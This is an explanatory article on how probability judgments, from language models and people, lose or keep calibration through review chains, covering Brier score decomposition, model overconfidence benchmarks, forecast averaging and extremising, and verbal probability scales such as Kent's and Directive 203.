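# Do AI Judgments Stay Calibrated Through Layers of Review?

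## What does it mean for a judgment to stay calibrated through a review chain?

A review chain is the sequence of people or models that handle a judgment between its first statement and its final use. For example, a language model reads the evidence and estimates a 70% chance that a supplier will miss a deadline. A second model condenses the answer into a briefing, an analyst edits the briefing, a supervisor decides whether it should go higher, and an executive approves it. The claim that reaches the executive can sound much firmer or much vaguer than the first model's estimate, even if nobody along the way learned anything new about the supplier.

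The 70% is a probability judgment, a number between 0 and 1 attached to a claim that will turn out true or false. A single judgment is hard to fault, because a 70% probability still allows for the supplier delivering on time. Judgments about many claims can be tested, usually for calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of claims given a probability of 70%, about 70% should prove true. Probabilities more extreme than the outcomes justify are overconfident, and less extreme ones are underconfident.

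Anyone who knows the base rate, meaning the share of claims in the whole set that are true, can state it for every claim and be perfectly calibrated without helping a person choose between claims. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the degree to which the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones. Writing about rain forecasts, Brier (1950) warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. For language models, *CALIBER* (2026) reports separate measures of calibration and discrimination because a model's confidence can be right on average and still fail to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

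### One score, two ways to fail

Brier's paper also introduced the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. A claim given a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it proves true and 0.49 if it proves false. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranged from 0 to 2, while the version in common use ranges from 0 to 1.

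In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of the result:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

To compute the parts, we sort the claims into groups that share a stated probability *p*. Let *f* be the fraction of a group's claims that are true, *w* the group's share of all claims, and *b* the base rate.

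- Outcome variance is *b*(1 − *b*).
- Discrimination is the sum over groups of *w*(*f* − *b*)².
- Calibration error is the sum over groups of *w*(*p* − *f*)².

Outcome variance depends only on which claims are in the set. Siegert shows that it equals the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, so it serves as a benchmark. Under the criterion in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if it scores below that benchmark, which requires more discrimination than calibration error. Siegert's derivation also shows that calibration error is exactly how much someone could improve the score by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed for it. Adjusting probabilities by a rule fitted to past outcomes is called recalibration.

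Suppose an AI system rates 1,000 claims, giving 400 a probability of 0.9, 400 a probability of 0.6 and 200 a probability of 0.2. Of these, 360, 240 and 40 prove true, so the frequencies match the ratings. The base rate is 0.64, and the outcome variance is 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.230. Calibration error is zero, discrimination is 0.066, and the Brier score is 0.164. The table shows how that score changes when a review chain alters the probabilities in various ways.

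| What reaches the end of the chain | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own numbers | 0.066 | 0 | 0.164 |
| Every claim at 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.230 |
| The 0.6 claims raised to 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.200 |
| The 0.6 claims raised to 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.016 | 0.180 |
| The 0.6 claims re-examined and sorted correctly into 200 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.3 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.128 |

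A chain that labels every claim 0.64 would pass any calibration check, because 64% of the claims are true. But the person at the end can no longer tell a strong claim from a weak one, and the score has risen to the benchmark.

Raising the 0.6 claims to 0.9 does a different kind of damage because it merges two groups. There are now 800 claims at 0.9, and only 75% of them are true. The score worsens by 0.036. Half of that is calibration error, which anyone with a record of outcomes could correct by relabelling this chain's 0.9 as 0.75. The other half is lost discrimination, which relabelling can't recover because the final document no longer shows which claims started at 0.6. If the editor had raised those claims only to 0.8, the groups would have stayed separate and relabelling could have repaired all of the damage.

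So a chain can fail by making the numbers wrong or by making them uninformative. The second failure is harder to undo, and a calibration check misses it. The last row of the table shows that a judgment can stay calibrated while its number changes. A reviewer who has real evidence should move the probability, and the score improves when the move is sound.

How much flattening or inflation matters depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a true claim gains 1 and acting on a false one loses 4, so acting is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.8. With the AI's own numbers, an executive acts on the 400 claims at 0.9 and finishes 200 ahead. After flattening, no claim is above 0.8, so the executive does nothing and gains nothing. After inflation, the executive acts on 800 claims, of which 200 are false, and finishes 200 behind. The inflated chain does more harm than the flattened one despite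 its better Brier score. If acting on a false claim lost only 1, the inflated chain would do better, gaining 400 against 280 for the flattened one. The Brier score in effect averages over all such stakes, so it is a fair general measure of a chain but a poor guide to any particular use of one.

### What the links do to a judgment

The same judgment may appear in a review chain as a probability, a phrase or a decision. Anyone who has the outcomes can score a probability. A phrase such as "likely" conveys expressed certainty, which is how sure a text sounds to a reader, regardless of the underlying probability. It loses information because readers attach different numbers to the same word. A yes-or-no decision combines a probability with the stakes, so a reader can't recover the probability from it. If a supervisor marks every claim above 0.5 as true and the rest as false, and the executive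 treats those marks as certain, 240 of the 1,000 are wrong and the Brier score is 0.240, which is worse than the score from stating the base rate for every claim.

A summary may keep a claim but drop its stated probability, and an editor may cut a "probably" for style. If such changes raise the expressed certainty without new evidence, they cause certainty inflation. This is not necessarily a calibration failure, because calibration depends on the probability the next reader takes away. A study that only counts hedging words therefore does not measure calibration. When a review step pools several opinions, the pooled probability can be miscalibrated even if each contributor is calibrated.

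Escalation means sending some cases, but not all, to another or a higher reviewer. It changes the set of judgments that reviewer sees, though it can leave their wording intact. If the analyst in the example forwards only the 0.6 claims, the supervisor sees 400 claims with a new base rate of 0.6. All 400 have the same probability, so the supervisor can't use it to discriminate between true and false claims.

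At sign-off, a person formally approves a judgment and then answers for it. Calibration helps that person less than one might expect. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman points out in a blog post on calibration and decision-making that calibration doesn't measure how good an individual decision is, while doctors, for instance, may have to defend individual decisions against a charge of negligence. An executive who approves one claim is in the same position. Hullman also notes that the theorems used to justify acting on a calibrated probability as if it were the true one assume a decision-maker who knows nothing else about the case. Organisations put reviewers into a chain because they expect them to have additional knowledge.

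### How well calibrated models are before any review

Errors already present in a number before review can't be attributed to the review chain, so the calibration of the initial judgment needs to be measured separately. Most of the evidence compares stated probabilities with outcomes, so it tests calibration itself rather than wording.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model attach a probability to its answer. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than the 0.1875 they would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

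These scores slightly favor accurate models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which makes the same benchmark 0.208. The volunteer's confidence was therefore a much better guide to which answers were right than Gemini's, although one person is a small sample.

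The gaps widen on harder material. In late November 2026, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers 2,500 expert-level questions, showed a typical gap of 20 to 57 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy for the nine of its top ten models with a reported gap. Some of this is an artefact of how the questions were chosen. The organisers admitted questions that several frontier models had answered incorrectly, so almost any confidence will look excessive.

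Models also overestimate their own chances of success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models, before they started command-line computing tasks, to estimate their chance of completing them. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its chance by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on another, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its success on open conjectures in geometry. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its forecasts averaged 0.617, but it solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the roughly 0.093 it would have scored by forecasting 10% for every conjecture. Still, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher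 forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. These forecasts are like the example's inflated chain before any review, because they are far too high but their order is fairly informative. The error is partly due to the design, since the model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which tends to select overestimates.

Models can also be underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in all four question categories that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports from quick experiments that recent frontier models underestimate their general capabilities. A reviewer who subtracted 20 percentage points from every AI probability would therefore improve some and worsen others. The model that knows the most also isn't always the one that guesses least. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a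 test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. That rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, so it describes the decision to answer rather than a probability.

Part of the miscalibration arises in training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The study then showed the tuned models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by 16 points when confidence was read from the model's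 internal word probabilities, 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "high". The confidence that enters a review chain therefore depends on how someone asked for it.

Further training can shrink the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small model's answers varied when it answered the same question repeatedly, recalibrated that measure against known outcomes, and trained the model to report the result. The gap fell from 42% to 7% on trivia questions, and to 3% on school mathematics, which the training had not covered. In mathematics, though, a wrong answer had only a 67% chance of receiving more doubt than a right one, compared with 82% on trivia.

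Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, offer a likely reason. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy. The predictions tracked true accuracy only on questions close to the training data, and on other questions they tracked how consistent the model's answers were. A model that makes the same mistake every time on unfamiliar questions will therefore still report high confidence, and the first reviewer will receive a number that looks the same as one for a correct answer.

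## Can calibrated contributors produce an uncalibrated result?

A review chain can produce a miscalibrated final number even if every number that enters it is calibrated and everyone involved is unbiased and honest. The fault can lie in the rule that combines the judgments. The right rule depends on how much the contributors' evidence overlaps, which no one can tell from their numbers alone.

Most of what researchers know about how contributors' calibration affects the calibration of the combined result comes from mathematics. The existing experiments measure calibration directly, but they combine judgments by formula instead of observing people review one another's work.

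### Two reviewers who both say 0.8

Suppose half the claims in a set are true and two reviewers check each one separately. Each reviewer has a signal, such as a document or a test result, that is correct 80% of the time, and the two signals err independently. Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, each assigning a probability of 0.8 when their signal supports the claim and 0.2 when it contradicts it.

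When both contributors report 0.8, the average is 0.8, but about 94% of those claims are true. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds start at 1. A favourable signal is four times as likely for a true claim as for a false one (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4. A second, independent favourable signal multiplies them by 4 again, giving odds of 16, or a probability of 16/17 (about 0.94).

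| What the reviewers say | Share of all claims | Average | Share that prove true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 94% |
| One 0.8, the other 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 6% |

The average is underconfident although neither reviewer is. Recalibration would turn its 0.8 into 0.94 and its 0.2 into 0.06. The average still beats either reviewer alone, with a Brier score of 0.131 against 0.160, and multiplying the odds correctly would give 0.118. An organisation that judged its chain by calibration alone would therefore reject an averaging step that improves its forecasts.

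If neither reviewer has evidence of their own and both repeat the output of one AI system that is right 80% of the time, someone who treats them as independent and multiplies the odds will report 0.94 when the correct probability is 0.8. The Brier score rises to 0.180, which is worse than with no review. With four people repeating the same output, the same mistake would give 0.996.

Real reviewers usually fall between full copying and full independence. If the second reviewer copies the first on half the claims and checks the others independently, both will say 0.8 for 72% of true claims and 12% of false ones. The odds that such a claim is true are then 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. When both reviewers say 0.8, the right probability can therefore be 0.80, 0.86 or 0.94, depending on how the second reviewer arrived at their number.

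### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

The example illustrates a general result. *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (Hora, 2004) showed that when experts each give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as a cost, a weighted average of well-calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration. For single events, *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, and that its probabilities are not extreme enough.

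In *Combining predictive distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) then covered both kinds of forecast in one theorem. They showed that if the contributors' distributions have the right width on the whole and sometimes differ, their average is too wide. To check the width of forecast distributions, a statistician notes the percentile at which each outcome falls. The distributions are too wide if these percentiles bunch around the middle. As Gneiting and Ranjan point out, an outcome's percentile under the averaged distribution is the average of its percentiles under the separate ones. An average varies less than its most variable component unless all the components move in lockstep, so the percentiles under the averaged distribution bunch around the middle.

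*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) shows that a weighted average of calibrated probabilities, or of other calibrated numerical forecasts, is uncalibrated if the weights are fixed before the forecasts are seen and at least two contributors with positive weight sometimes disagree. The average has the correct overall mean but stays too close to the base rate. The argument for two equally weighted reviewers has four steps. Call their probabilities *X*₁ and *X*₂, their average *A*, and the outcome *Y*, coded 0 or 1.

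- If *X*₁ is calibrated, its covariance with *Y* (a measure of how far the two move together) equals its own variance. The same holds for *X*₂.
- The covariance of *A* with *Y* is therefore the mean of the two variances.
- The variance of *A* is smaller than that mean, by a quarter of the average squared gap between *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- If *A* were calibrated, its covariance with *Y* would equal its variance. It is larger whenever the reviewers ever disagree, so the frequency of true claims rises faster than *A* does.

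In the example, an average of 0.8 is 0.30 above the base rate, while the observed frequency is 0.44 above it.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calculates the size of the error. The average's Brier score is better than the contributors' mean score by an amount that measures their disagreement. For two equally weighted reviewers, this amount is a quarter of the average squared gap between their probabilities. The score implied by the average's own probabilities is worse than the score it achieves by exactly twice this amount, so the average is underconfident. Greater disagreement therefore makes averaging more useful but leaves the result further from calibration. The two reviewers' disagreement is 0.029, so averaging improves their score from 0.160 to 0.131, while the averaged probabilities imply a score of 0.189.

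Other kinds of average don't solve the problem. For forecasts of quantities, Krüger examines averaging the contributors' percentiles instead of their probabilities. This tends to be less underconfident than averaging probabilities, but it also fails to preserve calibration. Satopää proves a broader result about any rule that stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast when contributors disagree, which covers trimmed means and, in most realistic cases, the median. If each contributor has a finite amount of information, such a rule can't use all the information their forecasts reveal, though it might still be calibrated.

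Satopää's explanation is based on how much evidence the contributors share. Suppose each forecast is the sum of a part that reflects shared evidence and a part that reflects private evidence. An equal average of two forecasts keeps the shared part whole but halves each private part. Averages therefore do well when nearly all the evidence is shared. For example, 787 people at a country fair in 1906 looked at the same ox and guessed its weight, and their mean guess was 1,197 pounds against a true 1,198. When an organisation chooses reviewers for their different expertise, more of their evidence is private, so averaging works less well.

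### How far to push the average

The usual remedy is extremising, which means pushing a pooled probability away from 0.5. The post *Aggregating forecasts* describes one method, which raises the geometric mean of the contributors' odds to a power fitted to past data.

When two reviewers both say 0.8, *g* is 4. If one copies the other, the result should stay at 0.8, so *a* should be 1. If their signals are independent, *a* should be 2, which raises the odds to 16 and the probability to 0.94. If one copies the other in half of cases, *a* should be about 1.3. So *a* is in effect an estimate of how little the contributors' evidence overlaps.

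Extremising has worked well with human forecasters who draw on varied sources. The Good Judgment Project collected thousands of probability forecasts about political and economic events, and Satopää reports that moving the average forecast away from 0.5 significantly reduced its squared error. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the fitted-odds method had better Brier scores than the mean, the median and two more elaborate rules, even though the real forecasts did not meet its statistical assumptions.

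Extremizing a combined forecast, which means pushing it further from 0.5, can make it overconfident when the contributors share a source. A factor fitted to a panel of independent analysts will be too large for analysts who have all read the same AI answer, and applying it will raise their combined forecast from 0.8 to 0.94 without justification. A company that introduces an AI system into an existing review process may increase the overlap between reviewers' sources without changing anything else about the process.

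When contributors are overconfident, averaging already corrects some of their error. Suppose the two independent reviewers say 0.94 and 0.06 where they should say 0.8 and 0.2. When they agree, the average is 0.94 or 0.06, and when they disagree it is 0.5. These are all the correct probabilities, so the average is perfectly calibrated even though both reviewers are overconfident. Extremising it with *a* = 2 would wrongly raise 0.94 to 0.996. Hora found, in data from training exercises, that averaging overconfident experts improved calibration rapidly up to five or six experts and only modestly beyond that. Since language models are often overconfident, a plain average of several may be closer to calibrated than the theorems suggest.

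The theorems show that an average is too close to the base rate, so it should be pushed away from the base rate, which need not be 0.5. In Satopää's example, two calibrated doctors, one with a scan and one with a blood test, each give a patient a 0.9 chance of being healthy. He treats both results as good news, so someone who saw both would go higher than 0.9. But if 95% of such patients are healthy, each doctor has lowered the odds of health from 19 to 9. Two independent results of that kind lower them to about 4.3, a probability of 0.81, so pushing the average up from 0.9 would make it worse.

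Organisations that can't estimate the overlap have some reason not to adjust the average. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, concludes that simple averages are hard to beat, even with weighting schemes that should be better in theory. It also warns that combining forecasts is unlikely to help if they all rest on the same or highly overlapping information. Most of the research it covers concerns forecasts that give a quantity without stating its uncertainty, so the findings are more relevant to accuracy than to calibration.

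### What the pattern of disagreement reveals

The frequency of disagreement provides information that no single report contains. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) illustrates this with two calibrated weather forecasters. The first gives a 1/3 chance of rain throughout the first two-thirds of a period and a 2/3 chance throughout the final third. The second gives a 2/3 chance throughout the first third and a 1/3 chance after that.

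The second forecaster says 2/3 only in the first third of the period, so it must rain on two-thirds of those days. The first forecaster says 1/3 throughout the first two-thirds of the period, and the rain in the first third is already enough to make that forecast correct, so the middle third must be dry. When both say 1/3, then, the correct probability is 0, and when one says 1/3 and the other 2/3, it is 2/3. Averaging their forecasts gives 1/3 and 1/2 instead. Extremising can't correct the second average, because it moves probabilities away from 1/2 and leaves 1/2 itself unchanged.

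Calibration rarely determines the answer this completely. For the general case, Guo and colleagues consider every set of true frequencies consistent with the experts' calibration and choose the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff across them. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds this rule efficiently. If the experts are exactly calibrated, the guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff of the best rule based on one expert's reports. But it can be lower than what someone could achieve by knowing how the experts got their information.

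The same reasoning applies to the two reviewers with 80% signals. Suppose an executive doesn't know whether their evidence overlaps, but knows that both are calibrated and that each of the two possible disagreements occurs on 16% of claims. These constraints imply that when both reviewers say 0.8, between 88% and 100% of the claims are true. An executive who needs a probability above 0.8 before acting would not act on the average of the two reports, which is 0.8, but can safely act on the pair. If the reviewers never disagreed, exactly 80% of the claims they both rated 0.8 would be true.

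This calculation doesn't require a record of which claims proved true, so it is attractive where outcomes arrive late. But it assumes that the reviewers are calibrated, which someone must eventually check against outcomes.

### Pools of language models

When outcomes are available, an organisation can use them to fit the pooling rule. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. They arranged the models in 16 overlapping groups and asked whether two weaker models could match the strongest one in their group. For each of 1,121 pairs, they fitted weights on half of the questions and tested the result on the other half.

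A fitted weighted sum equalled or beat the strongest model's Brier score for 28% of pairs, compared with 6% for a simple average. It beat both models in the pair for 96% of pairs, compared with 66% for the simple average. Its calibration error was no larger than the strongest model's for 69% of pairs. The fitted weights did not have to sum to one, so the weighted sum could also correct probabilities that were generally too high or too low.

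Fitted weights on the log-odds scale, which can extremise, helped calibration much less. They matched the strongest model's calibration for 26% of pairs, compared with 28% for an unweighted average of log-odds. By this measure, extremising did not visibly improve calibration, although it improved Brier scores somewhat.

These results probably overstate how well fitted pooling works. Peng and colleagues used the test questions themselves to identify the strongest model and the weaker ones. This shows that good pairs exist, but a user would still have to find one in advance. They also split related sub-questions at random, which could put parts of the same question in both halves of the data.

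Adding more models helped little. Some pool matched the strongest model in 11 of 16 groups with two members, 12 of 16 with three, and 11 of 16 with four or five. A plausible reason is that the models' forecasts overlap. Peng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Aitchison and co-authors, who found that forecasts from frontier models can be highly correlated and that somewhat weaker but more varied models can add a good deal of information. A leading model that reviews another may therefore largely repeat its judgment instead of checking it independently.

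### Conclusions that need several steps

Pooling combines several opinions about one claim, but contributors to a review chain also judge different claims, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose an AI system gives a 0.8 probability that a supplier has lost its source of a key part. An analyst who assumes this gives a 0.8 probability that the supplier can't replace the part within a month. A supervisor who assumes both gives a 0.8 probability that the delivery will be late. If the conclusion needs all three steps, its probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

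An executive who sees only the supervisor's 0.8 will overestimate the probability by 29 percentage points. All three contributors may still be calibrated, because each correctly answered a narrower question. The error comes from layering, or building a judgment on earlier judgments without carrying their uncertainty forward. US Senate investigators used the same term when they examined the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. With five steps instead of three, the correct probability would be 0.33, but the last contributor would still report 0.8.

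Multiplying the probabilities is only right if each one assumes that the earlier steps hold. If the three contributors each gave 0.8 without assuming anything about the other steps, the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the steps all hold or all fail together, and 0.4 if no two ever fail together. A supervisor's 0.8 may already account for the earlier doubts, in which case multiplying it by the earlier probabilities would wrongly reduce it to 0.51.

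A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. If late delivery still has a 10% chance when any step is wrong, its total probability is 0.56. The executive therefore needs to know the assumptions behind each number. Two judgments of 0.8 combine to 0.94 if the second independently confirms the first, 0.80 if it repeats the first, and 0.64 if it builds on the first.

### When the human gives only an answer

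So far every contributor has stated a probability, but human reviewers often just say yes or no. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) examines what happens when a formula combines a model's full probabilities with a single human answer. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues assume that both parties are calibrated with respect to the distinctions each can draw between cases, and that the human picks an answer at random in proportion to their probabilities. A person who is 90% sure the answer is yes would therefore say yes nine times out of ten.

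Even the best possible formula then preserves calibration only in relation to the model's information. If we know the combined probability, learning how the model would classify the case tells us nothing more about the outcome. Learning how the human would classify it does. The theorem applies when there are two kinds of case that the human can tell apart and four conditions hold:

- The human could give the same answer for both kinds.
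- The model sometimes gives identical probabilities for both.
- Among cases that look identical to the model, the true probabilities of the two kinds differ.
- The combined probability still reveals what the model said, so that errors can't cancel out across different model outputs.

Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a batch of claims, and an analyst can see that half of them deserve 0.9 and half 0.5. If the analyst can only say yes or no, and does so in the way the paper assumes, then 76% of the claims that get a yes are true, as are 57% of those that get a no. A formula that outputs 0.76 for a yes and 0.57 for a no is calibrated over the whole batch, but the analyst knows that 0.76 is too low for the strong claims and too high for the weak ones. Using the yes-or-no answers improves the Brier score only about a fifth as much as using the analyst's own probabilities would.

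In a simulation by Nalisnick and colleagues, the combined predictor had no calibration error within the model's groups of cases. Within the human's groups, the average error was 0.09 when the human's and model's information overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent.

The study also examines an established method that updates the model's probabilities using how often the human gives each answer when a given label is correct. The method assumes that, once we know the correct label, the human's answer is unrelated to the model's output. If both rely on the same features, the method counts the same evidence twice. Even if the model's original probabilities were exactly right, the updated ones would be overconfident, for the same reason as in the example of two reviewers who repeated one AI signal.

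To test this on real answers, the researchers used ImageNet-16H, which contains 28,997 classifications of images by 145 people. They varied the calibration of an image classifier without changing what it had learned, then combined each version with one human answer per image. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictor. Improving a classifier's calibration can therefore worsen the joint judgment of the classifier and a reviewer who looks at the same picture.

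The pattern reversed when the human and the model had separate information. In a test on images of skin lesions, a simulated human saw only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, while the model saw only the image. Combining the human's answers with those of the best-calibrated model gave the best results. This result did not hold when the simulated human also used the image, but it largely held when the researchers added noise or bias to the human answers. The simulated humans were computer models, however, and the experiments on real people covered only everyday images.

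Nalisnick and colleagues suggest gathering several human answers per case, which would gradually reveal the human's underlying probabilities. They also suggest the alternative of calibrating the model within the groups that the human can distinguish. Handing each case to either the human or the model avoids the combination problem, but the result then depends on the rule that decides who gets which case. Asking reviewers for a probability would be simpler, but Nalisnick and colleagues deliberately avoid relying on that because people are typically not good at stating calibrated probabilities.

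## What is lost when a probability becomes a phrase?

Reviewers usually express a probability they have in mind as a phrase, such as "likely" or "a real risk". The next person who needs a probability, perhaps to decide whether to replace a supplier, has to turn the phrase back into a number. Researchers have measured how converting probabilities into phrases affects forecast accuracy. Most evidence on converting phrases back into numbers shows only what people take the phrases to mean, which isn't a measure of calibration.

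### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues), which relies on a 1979 history by Peter Wyden. Their written assessment gave the plan "a fair chance". Its author, Brigadier General David Gray, later said he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but President Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

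The 30% figure, however, rests on Wyden's account, because the memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the defense secretary on 3 February 1961 contains no percentage. The memorandum also assesses a landing at Trinidad, a site that Kennedy later rejected in favour of the Bay of Pigs. And the "fair chance" may have been conditional. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* interprets it as the chance of success if significant local support developed within two days. On that reading, someone who correctly took the phrase to mean 30% would still have had to allow for the possibility that this support would not develop.

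Some of the doubt disappeared before anyone chose the phrase. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) reports that Gray's committee gave the Chiefs a somewhat pessimistic evaluation, which the Chiefs muted because they regarded the operation as the CIA's business. Officers who then inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the landing would fail without surprise. Together, these judgments imply that the chance of success was at most about 15%. The Chiefs nevertheless left the odds out of their next report to the president and said the plan could be expected to achieve initial success.

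### Fixed meanings for words

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent's own figure was 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%. A text that every reviewer has approved may therefore conceal wide disagreement about the probability it describes.

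Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, proposed fixed meanings for these phrases. They first listed odds for 11 phrases, but abandoned that list because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and the words could not convey them. They then started from the numbers and made a table with five phrases. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" before "possibility".

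The table never became a standard part of the estimates. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others objected to it in principle. The list of accepted synonyms grew, and drafters had little power over the people at the top of the review chain. Kent asks who could have told the head of the CIA, presiding over the final review, that the revision he had just written was not permissible. Writers also combine synonyms in a single phrase. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a strict reader of "we believe it likely" would multiply them and get 56%, but the writer almost always means 75% and has added "we believe" out of modesty.

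The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets a scale for likelihood in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of seven phrases or its listed synonym.

| Phrase in Directive 203 | Probability | Nearest phrase in Kent's table | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
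| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None | |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

On this scale, the Chiefs' 30% would have been "unlikely". But the scale does little to help a reader who knows only the everyday meaning of the words. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

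Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how sound a basis the analyst has for the judgment. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with one doubtful source might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and a later reviewer should expect new evidence to change that estimate much more than the coin's. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

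Likelihood and confidence still get mixed up. A National Intelligence University paper based on information up to April 2019 describes agencies that disagreed about what separates high, moderate and low confidence, and analysts who seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. It included a scale of likelihood phrases, but its key judgments used only "high confidence" and "moderate confidence", so readers who wanted a probability had to guess it from a rating of the evidence.

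### How much accuracy the words cost

To measure the loss from the first translation, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015, on 380 yes-or-no questions about world events. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range its phrase would cover, so that 70% became "likely" and then 67.5%, and recalculated the Brier scores. They repeated this with coarser vocabularies, including one with three confidence levels and another with only two categories, because a verb such as "we assess" implies little more than that a claim is probably true.

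| Forecasters | Brier score with numbers | Average rise: Directive 203 | Seven equal ranges | Three levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (each year's top 2%) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

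The best forecasters lose the most accuracy, because their fine distinctions contain real information. But the size of their average loss is partly an artefact, because the researchers calculated a percentage change for each question, and these changes become very large when the original score is close to zero. A 2% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounded to 25%, it scores 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. On the median question, superforecasters' scores worsened by 1.7% under Directive 203 and by 142% with two categories.

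Everyone else loses very little by using Directive 203's phrases. But a formula did all the translating, and it always converted a phrase to the midpoint of its official range. Kent's board members had no official ranges to consult, and their interpretations of one phrase differed by up to 60 percentage points. With about seven categories available, agreeing on what the phrases mean probably matters more than adding more of them.

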